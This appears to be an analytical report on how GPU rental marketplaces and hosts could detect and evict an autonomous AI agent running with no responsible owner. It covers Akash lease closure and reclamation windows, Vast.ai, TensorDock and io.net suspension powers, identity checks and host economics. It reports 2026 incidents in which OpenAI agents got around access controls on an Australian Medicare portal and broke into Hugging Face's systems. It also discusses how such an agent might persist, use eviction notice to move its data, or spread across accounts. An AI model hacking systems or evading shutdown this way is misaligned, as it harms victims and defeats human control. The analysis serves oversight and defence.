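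These deadlines also don't fit the way victims complain. A victim who looks up an IP address finds the network's abuse desk, but Akash's deadlines run only from a message sent through the host's own verified channel. Auditors would check that channel by sending a test message without warning, and could lower or revoke the rating of a host that didn't answer. But the test message has to be clearly marked as an audit, so a host could answer every test and ignore messages from strangers. Auditors would also review any available history of the host's responses. The proposal's examples are tenant reports, public incident logs and earlier audits, so auditors might never see a complaint that a victim sent privately.

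### Noticing in the 2026 incidents

Nobody can complain until someone notices the harm. Two incidents in 2026 involving OpenAI's own agents show how much detection can vary.

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got around the access controls on an Australian website for Medicare statistics and opened non-public files. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI discovered this on 11 August. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency behind the website, on 10 September, 84 days after the incident, by writing to a mailbox that researchers usually use to report security flaws. Services Australia informed the Australian Signals Directorate, which leads the investigation, five days later.

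The usual chain of complaints never started after an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare portal, because the government apparently hadn't noticed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found the breach while reviewing its agents' past activity, a review prompted partly by the Hugging Face attack, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. Officials also looked into the agent's activity on three other Australian websites, which Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said appeared to be "entirely normal" use of public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

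Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, noticed its intruder much sooner. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. By 16 July, when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had removed the intruder and reported the attack to law enforcement. It had also analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous agent was responsible, but it didn't yet know which model the agent used, and it named no operator.

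OpenAI had missed an earlier chance to act. According to its technical report on the attack, an alert on 27 June flagged activity in its research systems that looked like a search for ways into other machines. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but those on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI investigated and found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere.

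The two companies made the connection on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Reuters had reported that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat, and OpenAI replied that the reporting contained inaccuracies but did not specify them, according to Khaleej Times' *How OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026). The dates in OpenAI's later report are consistent with Reuters' main point.

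An address lookup might have led Hugging Face to the wrong party. The agents launched part of the attack from a container on Modal, a cloud platform, but the container belonged to one of Modal's customers. Modal's *a note on the hugging face agent incident* explains that the customer's application ran code submitted by anyone on the internet, without requiring a login. A complaint to Modal would have reached that customer, who had not launched the attack and did not control the agents. Stopping the container might have interrupted the attack, but the agents were running at OpenAI. A GPU host could likewise evict a tenant whose container somebody else had misused, or it could be running an agent whose victims were all complaining to other companies.

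OpenAI began shutting things down within hours of learning that its agents were involved. It did not report until 23 July that all work using that family of models had stopped, and staff then found one more version, which was little used, and shut it down on 29 July. Finding every copy of an agent can take days even for a company that controls the machines.

These delays are an imperfect guide to delays on GPU marketplaces. OpenAI had monitoring tools, staff on call and detailed records of its models' actions, so a hobbyist host would probably take longer to diagnose the same behaviour. But OpenAI was also testing its models' hacking skills, which gave staff an innocent explanation for the alert in June. A host that saw a stranger's container probing other networks would have less reason to dismiss it. Both incidents were also eventually discovered, and the average delay would be longer if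 it included undiscovered ones.

The most important difference is that OpenAI reviewed its records and warned the Australian government, which nobody would do for an ownerless agent. If the agent's victim also failed to notice, no complaint would reach the host, and the agent could keep running until something else stopped it. It might run out of money first, since 84 days of computing would cost the example tenant about $32,000, more than six times its deposit.

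## How an Akash provider closes a lease

An Akash host can evict a tenant by ending the lease with a single transaction, which normally takes about six seconds. It doesn't need the agreement of the tenant, a company or the other hosts. If the host agreed in advance to a reclamation window, a notice period of between one hour and 30 days, the blockchain prevents it from closing the lease until that period is over. The host can still switch off the machine, so the lease and the containers can end at very different times.

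### The ordinary procedure

The blockchain lists each lease, and Kubernetes, the program that runs containers across the host's machines, lists the workload running under it. To evict a tenant, the host has to find the same rental in both.

In Akash Network's guide for hosts, the host first queries the chain for all active leases under its own address, then lists the manifest records in its cluster. Each record's labels include the tenant's wallet address and three numbers that identify the deployment, the group of services within it and the order the host bid on. The host matches these to a lease on the chain. The wallet address alone may not be enough, since one wallet can hold several leases with the same host.

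Next, the host signs a MsgCloseBid message with its own key, and the tenant doesn't sign anything. Closing the bid ends the lease and frees the GPUs. Once the chain has recorded the transaction, the host's software should delete the containers, and the host checks both lists again to make sure the lease is gone from each.

According to an older guide, Akash Network's *Provider Lease Management*, the tenant stops paying for the lease once the bid closes, and the deployment changes from open to paused. Only the tenant can close the deployment, so the host has no control over the unspent deposit. If the example tenant's four leases draw on one deposit, an early eviction by one host means the deposit lasts about 417 hours for the other three instead of 312.5.

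### From the transaction to stopped containers

The delay on the chain depends mainly on how often it adds a block. Valopers' *Overview of Akash* showed a block time of 5.89 seconds on 6 December 2025. The upgrades planned for 4 March 2026 (Polkachu's *Prop 317*) and 11 June (Akash Network's *Mainnet 18*) are 1,441,070 blocks apart, which averages 5.94 seconds per block if both happened on schedule. A transaction sent at a random moment therefore waits about three seconds on average for the next block, and usually no more than six.

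Stopping the containers takes slightly longer. By default, Kubernetes asks a program to exit and kills it if it is still running 30 seconds later. If the host's software reacts promptly to the closed lease, the containers should be gone within a minute of the host signing the transaction, though this is an estimate, not a measurement like the block time.

A common cause of delay is a conflict between two transactions from the same account. The host's software submits bids from the host's account, and each transaction from an account carries a sequence number. If the software and a person both submit transactions within the same block, one can fail. Once somebody notices the failure, the host has to try again, which takes about another six seconds.

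A more serious problem arises when a lease's status on the chain doesn't match what is running on the cluster. The older guide uses "dangling deployment" for a lease that has closed on the chain while its containers keep running, typically because of a communication failure, and also for the reverse. Akash Network expects this to be rare but advises hosts to check for it occasionally. In the first case, an evicted agent would keep computing for free. The chain shows only that the agent has stopped paying, so a host has to check its own machine to be sure the agent has stopped running.

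### Four reason codes, none of them for abuse

When a host closes a bid, it can attach a number that gives its reason. The chain began storing these numbers on the lease with the March 2026 upgrade, according to Polkachu. Hosts have four to choose from:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 10000 | The workload or its environment is unstable |
| 10001 | The host is retiring the capacity |
| 10002 | Unspecified |
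| 10003 | The tenant didn't send a manifest in time |

None of these codes means that the tenant attacked somebody, broke the host's rules or had no owner. Akash Network's *Lease Termination Reasons* (2024) explains that tenants often blame the host when a lease closes, although they may have run out of money or their own container may have failed. The codes were meant to reduce that confusion and don't seem to have been designed for reporting misconduct.

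The most accurate code for a host that evicts a tenant for abuse is 10002 ("unspecified"), which is also the code in Akash Network's sample command. Hosts that copy the command will use that code whatever their reason for closing a lease. The example tenant's other three hosts could look up the wallet on the chain and see that a fourth host had closed its lease, but "unspecified" would give them no reason to inspect their own machines.

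The range of codes reserved for hosts, 10000 to 19999, has room for one that means abuse. Such a code would warn other hosts without a complaint from outside. But it would also put an unchecked accusation permanently on a public ledger, and the host making it might be mistaken or want an excuse to end a cheap lease. Hosts' software could also act on the code automatically, so that one host's error would end all of a legitimate tenant's leases. An abuse code would probably be useful for prompting other hosts to investigate a tenant, but dangerous if they evicted the tenant because of it.

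### Closing leases by image name

Hosts have evicted tenants on policy grounds, and some have automated it. From April 2023, Akash's documentation included a script titled *close leases based on image*. The host wrote a list of unwanted container images. Every five minutes, the script searched the cluster's manifest records for image names that matched the list and closed the bid for each match. The script did nothing until the host filled in the list, so the host still chose whom to evict.

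The script's examples were PacketStream and Traffmonetizer, two services that pay people for the use of their internet connections. A tenant who runs one of their programs on a rented machine earns money from a connection that the host pays for. Strangers' traffic also leaves from the host's address, so the host receives any complaints about it. Hosts didn't want this kind of business, even if the containers worked properly and their payments were up to date. A host that objects to ownerless agents on principle is in the same position.

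The script also shows how quick eviction can be when the host decides in advance. A forbidden container would run for at most about five minutes before the script found it, and for two and a half on average, plus a few seconds for the chain. But the script checks only names, so it would miss the same software under another name. Because it accepted partial matches, it could also evict a tenant whose image name happened to contain the same string.

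Closing a bid this way could put the host's transaction numbers out of step, and the host's software then had to restart. The 2023 *Praetor Funding Proposal*, from the makers of a tool for setting up and running Akash hosts, offered a tidier solution. By the end of June that year, they would connect Praetor to a moderation feature that would let hosts ban leases by image. The proposal is evidence that people expected hosts to want this, but not that the feature was ever finished.

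Akash Network's *Operations*, an overview of hosts' routine tasks, still lists blocking specific images, but the current lease-management guide provides no script for it and warns hosts against automating lease closure in the old way. It notes that the old script ran an outdated program inside the container that holds the host's Akash software, and that this container doesn't include the new command-line tool or the signing key. A scheduled job also can't use a key that requires someone to type a password.

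Akash Network doesn't reject automation altogether. Its guide sets out what a safe policy would need:

- a separate signing setup with as few permissions as possible, and a way for it to obtain its secret without a person present
- exact rules about what to allow or deny
- a record of every transaction
- protection against repeated attempts, and alerts that tell somebody what the policy has done

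It also tells hosts to test the policy in a mode that sends no real transactions and to keep private keys out of scripts and container images. This is a fair amount of engineering for a hobbyist who wants to exclude one kind of tenant.

Exactness is also the hardest of these requirements to meet when the workload is an ownerless agent. "Close any lease with this image" is an exact rule, but "close any lease with no responsible person behind it" depends on something the host can't observe.

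### Reclamation windows

Until June 2026, an Akash host that wanted to end a lease could either close it without warning or wait for the tenant to leave. *Resource Reclamation* (AEP-82), an Akash Network specification marked final on 11 June, added a third option. It was meant for hosts that need to repair or retire machines or move capacity around, and for tenants who would otherwise lose their data when that happened. The specification doesn't mention abusive tenants.

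The tenant and the host agree on the notice period before the lease begins. A tenant can state in its order the shortest notice period it will accept, and the chain then rejects any bid that offers a shorter one or none. This minimum must be between one hour and 30 days, though token holders can vote to change those limits. When the tenant accepts a bid, the chain stores the host's notice period on the lease.

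A host that wants such a tenant to leave goes through a longer procedure:

1. It sends a message called MsgLeaseStartReclaim, with one of the reason codes. The chain marks the lease as "reclaiming" and sets a deadline, which is the current time plus the window.
2. It waits. The specification has the host keep the workload running, and the tenant keeps paying the full rate.
3. After the deadline, it sends the usual MsgCloseBid.

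The chain rejects the provider's closing transaction if the provider skipped the first step or sends it before the deadline. The lease doesn't close automatically at the deadline, so it stays open if the provider forgets the final step. The tenant can leave at any point, and the lease also ends early if the deposit runs out.

The specification contains no exception for emergencies. A host that finds its tenant attacking a hospital has to give the same on-chain notice as a host planning routine maintenance. An exception would be hard to write because the chain can't check whether an attack is happening. If a host could end the notice window merely by alleging abuse, it could do so whenever somebody offered a better price for the GPUs, and the guarantee would give the tenant little protection. The chain could require an auditor or another third party to confirm the allegation, but AEP-82 doesn't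 provide for one.

A window also gives the tenant warning, because the chain publishes the start of reclamation, the host's reason and the deadline. An honest customer needs this notice to move its data, and an ownerless agent could use it to do the same. Without a window, the tenant's first sign of eviction is that its containers stop.

### Who has agreed to a window

A tenant can ask for a notice period before a provider closes the lease, but providers don't have to offer one. According to Akash Network's *Reclamation*, the setting is off by default, and providers that leave it off don't win orders that require notice.

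A host that turns the setting on gives up more than it may realize, because the software offers the same window on every bid. Suppose a host chooses 72 hours to attract cautious business customers. If the example tenant rents two of its GPUs without asking for notice, that tenant gets the 72 hours too. Setting the window back to zero affects only new bids, since existing leases keep the window the host originally offered.

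As of November 2026, Akash's standard command-line tool, akt v0.1.1, has no command to start a reclamation. Akash Network therefore advises hosts to enable windows only if they have another supported way of sending the message. A host that ignored this advice couldn't start the notice period, which it must do before it can close the lease. Even with a 24-hour window, the lease would then last until the tenant left, the tenant's money ran out or the host found another tool.

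Nobody appears to have published a count of the hosts that offer windows, though each bid on the chain shows its window, so anyone with access to the chain's data could count them. The number is probably small, because hosts need a recent version of the software and have to change a setting, and offering a window prevents them from moving the GPUs to a better-paying tenant at short notice. They also can't easily charge extra for a window, because the script that sets their prices receives no information about whether an order requires one. But hosts that want long-term business customers have a reason to offer windows anyway, and those hosts may own a disproportionate share of the data-centre GPUs.

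### Switching the machine off during the window

Akash Network tells hosts that once they have agreed to a time window, "you cannot terminate the lease" before it ends. A host can still stop the containers without ending the lease, either by using its administrator rights or by switching off the machine, and AEP-82 doesn't describe any way for the chain to detect or prevent this.

Suppose one of the example tenant's hosts has agreed to give 24 hours' notice, but finds the agent guessing passwords on other people's servers and decides not to wait. The host can stop the agent by deleting the whole workload from the cluster. Stopping only the container isn't enough, because Kubernetes would replace it.

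Cutting the power is cruder than closing the lease and can be less effective. If the host has other machines with free GPUs, Kubernetes may restart the agent on one of them. If it has only one machine, the agent will probably restart when the machine does, because the lease is still open. Cutting the power would also interrupt every other tenant on that machine.

A milder option is to leave the containers running but block their outside connections. This stops the password guessing at once and keeps the agent's files available for investigation. An agent that runs its own model on the GPUs could keep computing, but it could no longer reach its victims or customers.

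As far as the rules show, payments continue in all these cases. Akash Network describes an escrow that pays by time, with a payment from the tenant for every new block. Neither the escrow rules nor AEP-82 makes that payment depend on whether the containers are running. The host would therefore keep earning $4 an hour for two idle GPUs until somebody closed the lease.

Akash's own maintenance advice also leaves leases open while the workloads are down, and presumably the tenants keep paying. A contributor to the project, andy108369 (2023), reported in *provider will remove the leases during the k8s maintenance* that the host's software checks each workload and, after 40 failed checks, treats the deployment as failed and closes the lease. Hosts were therefore losing leases whenever they took a machine down for repairs. The recommended remedy, which Akash Network's *Updates & Maintenance* repeats,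 is to stop that software before starting maintenance.

Automatic closure shouldn't work on a lease with a reclamation window, because the chain rejects an early MsgCloseBid whether a person or a program sends it. The lease should stay open after the rejection, but it is unclear how the host's software behaves at that point.

A tenant that notices the loss can stop the payments by closing the lease. Akash Network advises tenants whose host goes down to wait 15 to 30 minutes before moving elsewhere, and to allow 24 hours if the host isn't responding to messages. At the example tenant's rates, a tenant that waited that long would pay $1 to $2 in the first case and $96 in the second. An agent with a copy on another machine could notice the loss and close the lease, as a person could. If the deleted container held the only program with access to the wallet, nobody would close the lease, and the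 host could collect payments for the whole window and beyond.

A dishonest host could delete a tenant's work, keep the money and call it an outage. An honest host that evicts an abusive agent early would look the same on the chain, which records payments and messages but not whether the service was running.

A provider that closes a lease faces mild penalties. Providers post no permanent collateral, according to Akash Network. They deposit some AKT, Akash's token, for each bid and lease, and get it back when the bid closes. An earnings script in the older guide assumes a deposit of 0.5 AKT per lease, about 90 cents at the guide's price, though the amount may have changed since. A provider that shuts down a workload but can't close the bid has to wait to get this deposit back, and AEP-82 has no provision for confiscating it.

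The remaining risk to the host is to its reputation, because tenants choose hosts partly by their uptime record and by what other customers report on Discord, the chat service where the Akash community meets. Turning off a whole machine would probably damage the uptime record. Deleting one container might not affect that record, so any harm to the host's reputation would depend on the tenant complaining. A business whose container was deleted during a 30-day notice period would have good reason to complain, and could cite the notice period recorded on the blockchain. An ownerless agent might also complain, but the host could reply by publishing its logs of the attack, and other customers might well think better of the host.

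A window does little to protect an agent from a host that has caught it doing harm. It better protects an agent from a host that merely dislikes ownerless agents, because that host would be breaking a promise to a tenant that had paid and behaved.

### No window, 24 hours and 30 days

The table shows how long a host needs to close one of the example tenant's leases on the chain, counted from when it decides to. These times assume that the host can send the reclamation message and that the agent doesn't leave first.

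| Window | Time to close the lease | Basis | Rent the host earns meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 6 seconds | Measured block time | Less than 1 cent |
| 24 hours | 24 hours and about 12 seconds | Fixed by the lease | $96 |
| 30 days | 30 days and about 12 seconds | Fixed by the lease | $2,880 |

The extra 12 seconds are for the two transactions. In every row, a host willing to break its promise can stop the containers within minutes.

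If three hosts have no window and the fourth agreed to 30 days, three copies can disappear within a minute while the fourth keeps its lease for a month. The $5,000 deposit would cover that month, since it can pay one host $4 an hour for about 52 days. If all four hosts had agreed to 30 days, the deposit would run out after 13 days unless the agent added more.

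## What the companies behind Vast.ai, io.net and similar marketplaces can do

Removing the example tenant from Akash requires four independent hosts to each decide to evict it. The hosts on Vast.ai are just as independent, but all four rentals also run through one company, which can probably end them all whether or not the hosts agree.

### One account behind four machines

Vast.ai's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which invites researchers to look for security flaws, is a good guide to what the company runs. It covers the web console, the billing system, the matching and pricing engine, and the provider daemon, a program that runs on every host's machine. It excludes data centres that Vast.ai doesn't control. So the company knows which account is renting the GPUs, holds the tenant's money and has its own software on the same machine as the tenant's container, even though it doesn't own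 the GPUs.

That software can stop containers. According to the *Vast.ai Documentation*, when a tenant asks to reboot, Vast.ai's system runs Docker's stop and start commands on the host's machine. Destroying a container permanently deletes it and all its data. These commands are meant for tenants managing their own rentals, but the company runs the system that carries them out, so it could almost certainly stop or destroy a container without the tenant's request.

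Hosts have weaker tools. The documented commands let them advertise a machine, withdraw it from sale, schedule maintenance, set a minimum price and remove expired contracts, but not end another person's current rental. A host can still use its administrator rights to kill the container, at the risk of breaching its contract, but Vast.ai seems to have no equivalent of the message that closes a lease on Akash.

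With a company involved, the time until the example tenant is completely gone becomes

T = min(T_company, max(T_1, T_2, T_3, T_4)),

where each T is the time that party takes to notice, decide and act. The slowest host no longer determines the result if the company moves first.

This matters most for detecting the agent. If each host independently had a 50% chance of spotting it in a given week, all four would spot it only about 6% of the time, but at least one would do so about 94% of the time. Complete removal on Akash requires all four to spot it, whereas on Vast.ai one could be enough, provided that host tells the company and the company acts. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, since one host's mistake could lead the company to end all of a legitimate customer's rentals.

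A company is also easier for the authorities to deal with than a scattered group of hosts. Vast.ai's *Data Processing Agreement* is part of the customer's contract with Vast.ai Inc., which has an address in Los Angeles. Its *Privacy Policy* (2025) allows the company to disclose personal information in response to a court order or just a law enforcement agency's request for cooperation.

### What a suspension does to running containers

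As of May 2026, Vast.ai's documentation index lists no page on account suspension, though it does list one on taxes for hosts. It is unclear whether a suspended tenant's containers stop immediately or run until the tenant's balance runs out.

The closest documented case is an account that has run out of money. Tenants buy credits in advance, and balances update every few seconds. According to Vast.ai's *Billing* page, when a balance reaches zero, all of the tenant's containers are automatically stopped but not destroyed. The files stay on the machine so the tenant can copy them, and the company keeps charging for storage. Vast.ai therefore already stops containers on other people's machines when a tenant's balance runs out, and it could use the same mechanism when it suspends an account.

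Other companies state their suspension rules more explicitly. When Google suspends a cloud project for breaking its rules, it shuts down the project's workloads and emails the owners to explain how to appeal, according to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*. Google owns its machines, so its policy reflects common industry practice but isn't direct evidence about marketplaces. GPUhub, a GPU rental service, may suspend a customer until the offending material is removed. The customer still has to pay for the suspended time under GPUhub's *Custom Instance Agreement*.

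The table assumes the example tenant holds its $5,000 as credit in one Vast.ai account. All times are estimates, counted from the company's decision.

| Action by the company | What happens to the four containers | Time until they stop |
|---|---|---|
| Block the login and the keys that the agent's programs use | They keep running on the remaining credit | Up to 13 days |
| Set the balance to zero | They stop, and their files remain | Probably under a minute |
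| Stop the containers directly | They stop, and their files remain | Probably under a minute |
| Destroy the containers | They stop, and their files are gone | Probably under a minute |

A company that only blocked the login would exclude the agent without evicting it.

Stopping the containers is usually a better first step than destroying them, because deletion is irreversible and the files might show what the agent did and whether anyone is responsible for it. If the suspicion turns out to be wrong, the customer can restart its work.

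These times assume that each machine is online and that the host hasn't interfered with the company's software. A machine that had lost contact with Vast.ai couldn't receive the command, although its container might still be running. A host could tamper with the daemon to keep a good customer, but it would risk its place on the marketplace for $96 a day.

### Rules about what tenants run

TensorDock, another marketplace with independent hosts, prohibits many uses in its *Acceptable Use Policy (AUP)* (2024), including spam, phishing, malware, unauthorized access to systems, and cryptocurrency mining without written permission. AITech's *Compute Marketplace Terms and Conditions* has a similar list for a marketplace that accepts cryptocurrency, and warns that violations may lead to immediate termination and referral to the authorities.

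Some of TensorDock's rules are broad enough to apply to a well-behaved agent. One prohibits "monitoring, crawling, or scraping any System", which, read literally, could cover an agent that collects prices from shopping websites. Another prohibits excessive automated bulk activity. TensorDock has full discretion over how to respond to a suspected violation, even an unintentional one. If it wanted to remove an agent, it would probably find a suitable rule without having to establish whether the agent had an owner.

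The other companies' rules are less certain. Vast.ai sets out acceptable use in its terms of service, according to its own directory, *Vast.ai GPU Cloud Computing Resources (2025)*. The terms presumably also contain its exact prohibitions and any promise of notice. ConductAtlas' *Acceptable Use Restrictions* reports that the terms of RunPod, another GPU rental company, restrict the kinds of workload customers may run. ConductAtlas is a third party and labels this summary low-confidence, so the summary is poor evidence about which workloads RunPod bans or how it enforces the ban.

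Running an AI agent is unlikely on its own to get a tenant into trouble on Vast.ai, because the company's documentation includes guides to an AI assistant called OpenClaw, to autonomous AI research and to a coding loop that runs overnight. A container in which an agent works unattended for hours may belong to a customer who followed one of these guides. The example tenant differs from that customer only in having no responsible person behind it, which is more a matter of who may hold an account than of what the account may run.

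### Who may hold an account

TensorDock's *Terms of Service (TOS)* (2024) require users to be at least 18 and to keep their account information accurate and up to date. The company may verify that information before letting them order, and it may refuse to sell to any user without notice. People it has removed may not open another account without its written consent. dstack, which resells capacity from other cloud providers through dstack Sky, also requires users to be adults and to give accurate details.

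These rules apply more directly to an agent with no owner than any list of prohibited uses does. An agent that opens its own account can't truthfully claim to be 18, and if it invents a person, its account information is false. TensorDock could remove it for either reason, even if it had never harmed anyone.

A company can have such a rule without checking that people follow it, however. TensorDock reserves the right to verify account details but doesn't promise to do so. Vast.ai's *Privacy Policy* describes names, addresses, phone numbers and payment details as information that users mostly provide themselves. The company investigates some of its hosts much more thoroughly. *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance* describes how it compiles documents on the ownership, identity and source of funds of its data-centre partners. This makes commercial sense, since customers want to know that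 their data is safe, but Vast.ai may therefore know far more about a GPU's owner than about its user.

A marketplace could check its renters just as carefully. MicroDC's *Terms of Service* (2026) require both renters and hosts to upload a government identity document and pass a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. An agent would struggle to pass this honestly on its own. But MicroDC is little known, and a larger marketplace might lose customers to competitors if it required the same.

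Even a perfect check at sign-up would miss an agent that became ownerless later. The account would still carry its creator's verified name, and the containers would keep running. Repeating the check every month would catch some of these cases, but the example tenant's 13-day deposit might well run out before the next check.

Companies can connect several accounts to one user more easily than an individual host can. If the agent had opened a separate account for each of its four rentals, suspending one would leave the other three. Vast.ai's *Privacy Policy* allows it to search its users for people with several identities, and it keeps a history of changes to account information to investigate fraud. Its documentation shows that it also stores the IP addresses each account has connected from. An individual host has none of these records. Finding all the accounts could still take a while, given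 that OpenAI needed days to find every copy of its own models on systems it controlled.

### Laws that would require identity checks

Governments could make such checks compulsory. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would require American providers of rented computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposed definition covered services that supply computing resources on which customers can run software they choose. On a plain reading, that includes Vast.ai, no matter who owns the machines. Akash would be a harder case because no company has to open an account for the tenant, so the duty might fall on each American host separately.

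It is unclear whether that proposal has become binding by late 2026, so it would be a mistake to count it among these companies' existing duties. It also wasn't designed for ownerless agents. A company would first have to establish which of its customers were foreign, and an agent with no owner has no nationality to report.

### Monitoring, notice and complaints

The table compares what three marketplaces publish about supervising their tenants. "Unclear" means the question is unresolved; the company may still have a rule on it.

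| | Vast.ai | TensorDock | io.net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Set out in its terms of service | Long published list | Unclear |
| Identity at sign-up | Contact and payment details supplied by the user | Adults only, with details the company may verify | Unclear |
| Monitoring | Continuous monitoring for security threats | May intercept traffic when a tenant breaks the rules | GPU performance, usage for billing and activity logs |
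| Notice before suspension | Unclear | No general promise of notice | Unclear |
| Where to report a tenant | Unclear | A published email address | Unclear |

Vast.ai doesn't specify what its continuous monitoring covers. Its systems can retrieve a container's logs, so it could monitor a tenant fairly closely. But the *Data Processing Agreement* limits its use of personal data to the customer's documented instructions, except where the law requires otherwise. Routinely reading customers' files would fit badly with that limit, while monitoring balances, GPU load and connection times would be easier to defend.

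Genesis Cloud, a conventional GPU cloud, draws the line in about the same place. According to its *When does an organization get suspended or banned*, it suspends customers whose usage patterns look suspicious but doesn't monitor what happens inside their machines. GPUhub likewise reserves the right, in its *Anti Mining Agreement*, to watch usage patterns for signs of mining. Mining is relatively easy to detect this way, but a company looking for ownerless agents would have the same problem with false alarms as the hosts.

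TensorDock promises advance notice only when it deletes servers that put too much strain on its infrastructure or its hosts'. For other suspected violations, it can suspend or terminate an account or remove its data at its discretion. It reserves the right to investigate but accepts no obligation to do so. If a victim writes to its abuse address, the policy therefore allows TensorDock to remove the tenant within the hour or never reply.

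Vast.ai aims to assess newly reported security flaws within five business days, but its policy explicitly excludes the workloads that users run, so this target doesn't apply to complaints about tenants. If it handled abuse complaints at the same speed, the example tenant could spend about $2,688, more than half of its deposit, before anyone had assessed the complaint. Vast.ai's documentation also describes a system for reporting problems with a host's machine, but the documentation's index lists no page on how a host can report a tenant. There is a 94% chance that at least one host notices, but that helps little if the host doesn't know whom to tell.

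Outsiders harmed by a workload may not learn that it runs on a machine rented through Vast.ai. When Nanos and colleagues looked up the IP address of a machine in Czechia that they had rented through Vast.ai, it pointed to one of two other organizations, E-Infra or Zoner Cloud. A complaint about that machine would probably have gone to that organization instead of Vast.ai.

Once a complaint reaches someone at the company who takes it seriously, the company would probably decide within a day or two and stop the containers soon afterwards. TensorDock's policy gives no figures for how often or how quickly the company uses its powers. A dated case of a marketplace removing a tenant would be much better evidence than a policy listing what the company may do.

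An agent might also be able to appeal. TensorDock's staff review requests for reinstatement, and the company may restore an account if the user has fixed the problem and agrees to follow the rules. A capable agent could write a suitable appeal, but the staff could then ask for proof that a person was responsible for the account, which would be much harder for an ownerless agent to provide.

### Blocking a machine and stopping a job on io.net

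When io.net's documentation mentions blocking a worker, it means a host's machine. The help page *Why is my worker Blocked?* gives six reasons:

- the machine has more than eight GPUs
- the number or model of its GPUs has changed
- its GPU use has reached a threshold set by the company
- it is in a prohibited region and connects through a VPN, a service that can disguise a computer's location
- it pretends to have different hardware
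- it shares a network hardware address with another worker

Most of these rules seem designed to stop hosts from collecting rewards they haven't earned. None concerns what a customer is running, and the page doesn't explain what happens to a customer's job when the machine running it is blocked. The rule on heavy use doesn't distinguish a host that uses its GPUs for something else from a host with a busy customer, so an agent that kept its GPUs fully loaded could conceivably get its host blocked. The agent would then lose the machine, but its account would be unaffected.

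Io.net has also excluded whole classes of hardware. According to the *Overview* in its documentation, hosts with certain older Apple computers had from 3 to 21 April 2025 to switch to newer models before support ended. The company set this deadline without a vote or negotiation with each host.

The evidence that io.net can stop a customer's job is less direct but still strong. The company's backend manages the machines, the clusters of GPUs that customers rent, customer accounts and billing. Hosts' machines log in to the network with access tokens, and in May 2025 io.net warned that some older tokens could expire after a year and take the machines offline. Because io.net creates the customer's cluster and its login system can disconnect the machines in it, the company can very probably shut the cluster down. This is an inference from the system's design, since blocking a machine is not the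 same as stopping a job.

Io.net could also cut the tenant's connection, since it runs through the company's server. For a person who controls a job from a laptop, this would be almost as bad as losing the machine. But it might barely affect an agent running inside the container, because the agent doesn't need to log in from outside and its own internet connections may not use that server. To evict such an agent, io.net would have to stop the container itself.

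io.net has made at least one change that would make renting harder for a tenant with no person behind it. On 1 October 2025, it ended self-service rental of bare metal (whole machines without virtualization) and told customers who wanted it to contact the sales team. Customers could still rent virtual machines without talking to anyone. The announcement gives no sign that io.net was thinking about agents, but requiring customers to talk to a salesperson is a simple way to check that a person is involved.

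### Decentralized machines and central accounts

Io.net's description of its network seems to rule out this much control. The network connects hosts' machines in a mesh, in which each machine can communicate directly with the others. The company claims that the network has "no single point of failure" because it has no central gateway, and that traffic is harder to trace because it can take many paths.

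The claim may be accurate for equipment failures, since the rest of the mesh can route traffic around a host's broken machine. But that doesn't make the network independent of the company that runs it. io.net's own description of its architecture includes a single customer database, a single billing system and a company server through which tenants log in, so the company could close an account without disturbing the mesh.

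Vast.ai claims only to be a marketplace that connects GPU owners with customers, which is accurate. This kind of decentralization gives tenants more choice and probably lower prices, but little protection from the company.

Independent ownership limits a company's power in one way. Vast.ai can end a rental and stop a container through its software, but it can't keep a host from doing business elsewhere. A host who valued a tenant's money enough could make a private arrangement with the tenant, and the company's account records, balance and stop command would no longer apply. The tenant would probably have to propose this, because Vast.ai hosts have no established way to contact their tenants.

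## Whether a paid host has reason to investigate or evict

Each of the example tenant's four hosts earns $96 a day from a customer who never contacts it. A host that cares only about money should usually leave this tenant alone, because eviction costs it certain income and the trouble it avoids may never come. Eviction makes more sense if the tenant puts the income from the host's other GPUs at risk. The marketplace also matters. On Akash, ending a rental early currently costs a host almost nothing beyond the lost rent, while on TensorDock it can cost five times the rent.

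### Rent against risk

Eviction pays when

pL > R + F,

where p is the probability that keeping the tenant leads to a loss that eviction would have prevented, L is the size of that loss, R is the rent the host gives up before it finds another tenant, and F is any penalty for ending the rental. The loss might come from complaints, a suspended internet connection, legal trouble or other tenants leaving.

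Suppose one of the hosts has an eight-GPU machine and rents two GPUs to the agent and the other six to other customers at the same price. The machine earns $11,520 in 30 days, of which the agent pays $2,880. If the host's internet provider cut off the machine for those 30 days because of the agent, the host would lose all $11,520. If the host evicted the agent and found no replacement, it would lose $2,880. Without a penalty, the host would therefore expect to lose less by evicting the agent if the chance of being cut off is above 2,880 / 11,520, or 25%.

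The table gives this break-even probability for three illustrative losses, again without a penalty.

| Loss from keeping the tenant | GPUs stay empty for 30 days ($2,880 lost) | New tenant after two days ($192 lost) |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 in fees and staff time | Eviction never pays | 19% |
| $11,520, the machine's income for 30 days | 25% | 1.7% |
| $50,000 of confiscated hardware | 5.8% | 0.4% |

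The 25% is the agent's share of the income at risk, so it depends on what else the host owns. A hobbyist with only two GPUs would lose the same $2,880 from eviction as from disconnection, so eviction would make sense only if disconnection were certain. A data centre with 100 GPUs behind one connection would have reason to evict once the chance of disconnection reached 2%.

The $2,880 also depends on the agent continuing to pay for a month. If it never adds to its $5,000 deposit, each host can expect only $1,250, and the 25% falls to about 13%.

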